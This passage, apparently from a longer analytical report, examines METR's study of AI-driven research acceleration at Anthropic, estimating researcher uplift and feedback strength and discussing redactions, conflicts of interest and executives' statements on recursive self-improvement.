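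Revenue offers some evidence on that second loop. Todd found that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration could come from Anthropic's growing share of the total, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If Anthropic starts with a tenth of the total, and OpenAI keeps growing 3.5-fold a year and Anthropic tenfold, combined growth rises from 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold and then 6.6-fold in successive years. Revenue will be a better test once Anthropic makes up most of the total, because the combined rate can then keep rising only if Anthropic itself speeds up.

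### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, uses this reasoning to estimate a roughly tenfold uplift. She assumes that AI caused the whole doubling and that training compute and the supply of experiments kept growing at their old pace. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, and labour and experiments matter equally, the required uplift is ninefold.

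The next table starts from nine and changes one assumption at a time, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find.

| Change | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| AI caused 80% of the acceleration | 6.8 |
| Progress sped up 1.4 times, as in METR's estimate for all developers | 3.2 |
| Algorithms used to supply two thirds of progress | 6.3 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.5 | 7.4 |
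| The supply of experiments has doubled relative to its old trend | 4.5 |
| Labour replaces experiments less easily (an elasticity of 0.89) | 11 |
| Labour cannot replace experiments at all | No uplift is enough |

Two of these changes would each cut the required uplift by half or more, and both are plausible. One is METR's own estimate for the industry, and the other is close to Tadepalli's argument. Combining them reduces the required uplift to 1.6. The last row raises a different problem for Cotra. If extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments, a doubled pace would be evidence that experiments had grown, but would not show how fast the researchers were working.

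Cotra notes that the tenfold figure agrees surprisingly well with what Anthropic's staff report. Brinsa describes informal Slack polls in October, in which employees voted with emoji and said, on average, that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The agreement adds little support, since people who overestimated AI's help in earlier surveys could easily be doing so again.

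A small experiment gives a more reliable comparison. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If Opus 4.6 had doubled researchers' productivity, as the median Anthropic employee estimated, Fable 5 would bring the total to about 3.6 times. That is well short of ten, though Anthropic's best internal model may be better than Fable 5. The experiment was a pilot with a single task whose results were easy to measure, and AI would be expected to help more with such a task than with the rest of a researcher's job.

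### Why the feedback can still be below the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues finished their calibration in September, before METR published its study. They estimated that each additional index point had raised research productivity by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, compared with the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration. This gives a reproduction number of about 0.6 (9 divided by 15).

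Feedback of roughly that strength should about double the pace of progress. By the formula for the atomic pile, a reproduction number of 0.6 eventually makes progress 2.5 times as fast as before, if staff and chips keep growing at their old rates. The same formula gives k = 1 − 1/m, where k is the reproduction number and m is the new pace divided by the old, so we can convert each of METR's figures into an estimate of the feedback.

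| METR's figure | Pace compared with before | Reproduction number if the pace has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 0.29 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 0.47 |
| Top of the 95% interval | 2.8 | 0.64 |
| Upper figure that would not have surprised METR | 3 | 0.67 |

These numbers assume that AI feedback caused the whole acceleration. If it caused only 80%, the main estimate falls from 0.47 to 0.42.

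The table doesn't prove that AI research is below the threshold. The formula gives a number below 1 for any steady pace, however fast, so the result depends on the assumption that the pace has settled, and it may still be rising. The pace reaches 1.96 two generations after the feedback starts if k is 0.6, and 2.1 after only one generation if k is 1.1. METR's measurement is consistent with both cases, but another year of measurements might distinguish them. If each generation takes six months and nothing else changes, the pace by autumn 2027 would be about 2.3 in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

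The November evidence also allows a rough update of the 9% estimate, which came from a fourfold uplift over 16 index points. At 1.9 times the old pace of 15.7 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about 15 more points between the spring and October. If the uplift rose to twelvefold over the same period, as the Slack polls suggest, it has grown by an average of about 8% per point since the launch of coding agents. For growth to have averaged 15% per point over the last half-year, the uplift would have had to reach about 33-fold.

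METR's experiment with the fine-tuning script supports the same conclusion. A speed-up of 1.8 times would meet the standard of 15% per index point only if Fable 5 were no more than about four points ahead of Opus 4.6. A lead that small would be surprising, because Mythos Preview was already about eight points ahead of Opus 4.6 in April. If Fable 5's lead were also eight points, the gain would be 7.6% per point.

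The required gain of 15% per point could also change, because it depends on how quickly algorithmic efficiency grows compared with research effort. If algorithms now improve three times as fast as they did when efficiency tripled each year, efficiency would grow 27-fold a year. Research labour would also grow 27-fold if staff triples and the uplift keeps tripling every half-year. If experiments triple and have the same weight as labour, research effort would grow ninefold. The return to research would then be 1.5 instead of 1, and the required gain would fall to about 10% per point. However, if labour makes up only half of research effort, only half of the 8% counts. The formula for the return to research also assumes steady growth, so it does not strictly apply to a year of acceleration.

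None of these calculations puts the feedback above the threshold, but the inputs are too uncertain to rule that out. Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the return has risen recently. The two rough surveys used here don't show such a rise, but their questions differed and they may not be precise enough to detect one.

### What superintelligence within a year would require

Cotra's article is subtitled "If acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". If the pace of progress stays at twice its old level, another year brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again every six months, the year brings 4.3 years' worth, and if it doubles every three months, 10.8. The extrapolation therefore requires the pace to keep rising quickly, which is the self-sustaining case. The calibration by Cunningham and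 colleagues is evidence against that case.

Speeding up overall progress also requires a much larger speedup, or uplift, for researchers. Under Cotra's assumptions, for overall progress to go from twice to four times its old pace, algorithms must improve at seven times their old pace, and the uplift must rise from 9 to 49. For progress at eight times the old pace, the uplift must reach 225. Both of these higher uplifts would need to be larger still if easy ideas ran out faster. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which a researcher experiences ten days for every day outside. Experiments still run outside the time warp, so a researcher with an uplift of 225 would spend most of their time in it waiting for results unless the company found ways to learn from smaller or fewer runs.

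METR's findings favour Cotra on this point. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's study found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. METR may have good evidence that experiments will not hold progress back soon, but outsiders cannot compare it with the estimates of Whitfill and Wu, which disagree on this question.

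In a less extreme extrapolation, quoted by Mowshowitz, Todd extends Anthropic's internal data on research automation and projects that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Full automation would remove one of the main constraints on the feedback, the tasks that only people can do, but it would not by itself show that the feedback had crossed the threshold.

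### Limits of the evidence

METR's finding concerns tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report that METR warns it could be overstating the acceleration if "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, have not sped up as much. This matters for the feedback because researchers do both kinds of work. If only gradable work has accelerated, the other kind will become a growing share of the remaining work.

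One check is to look outside the companies for the results of faster research. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Such records don't depend on any company's benchmarks or its employees' impressions, but the number of discoveries also depends on how many people are looking and what they choose to publish. The study also predates the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October. Even a clear rise in mathematical discoveries would be weak evidence that AI finds better training methods at the same rate.

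The redactions are a more serious obstacle. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could reveal only that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on it. The removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues list growth in algorithmic efficiency among the biggest unknowns in their calculation. So Anthropic has the figure that could do most to settle whether the feedback is above the threshold, and METR has seen at least an estimate of it, but the public has seen neither.

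Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive. Brinsa objects that the public got the verdict without the evidence, and that delay in publishing such evidence leaves less time for oversight. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz supports the idea.

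The study had other weaknesses, which METR disclosed. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the study. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

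Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when the study came out, in what Chan and Huamani describe as possibly the largest offering ever. A company in that position may benefit from a finding that its products are improving twice as fast, and from keeping the methods behind the improvement secret. These interests are not enough reason to dismiss the result. METR took no fee, and Mowshowitz says that its team had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Because the result exceeded these expectations, it is less likely to reflect wishful thinking.

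In the registration document for its share offering, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its own policy. Companies use these documents to warn investors about risks, so the phrase may reflect legal caution as much as a new measurement. Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, judging from METR's study and the policy's wording. She could be right even if the feedback is still well below the self-sustaining threshold, because the policy defines its threshold by the speed of progress, not by whether that progress sustains itself.

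### Who says that it has begun

In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that recursive self-improvement, which he defined as "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", was now the main driver of progress. He warned that, if left unchecked, it could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI. His definition is broad enough to include research that people still direct, so his claim does not imply that progress would keep accelerating with staff and chips held fixed.

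A joint statement backed by the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, is more cautious. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, reproduces it on his website. It says that leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and that there is a real risk of capability growing beyond human understanding and control. It calls for the option to gain time, and notes that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

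Mowshowitz wrote in November that AI was obviously already accelerating research, and that a naive extrapolation put fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. He based this on METR's figures and on what people inside the companies had been saying for months. But he also wrote that it might not happen, because the estimates could be wrong, unexpected bottlenecks could appear or the companies could decide to stop. Naam had looked at the same year's progress in September and seen no sign of acceleration. METR's index has since given him a reason to reconsider that observation, but not his estimate that the feedback is too weak to sustain itself. He puts the feedback at 0.1 to 0.2, which implies a speed-up of at most 1.25 times. That is below METR's 95% interval but within the range of its alternative analyses.
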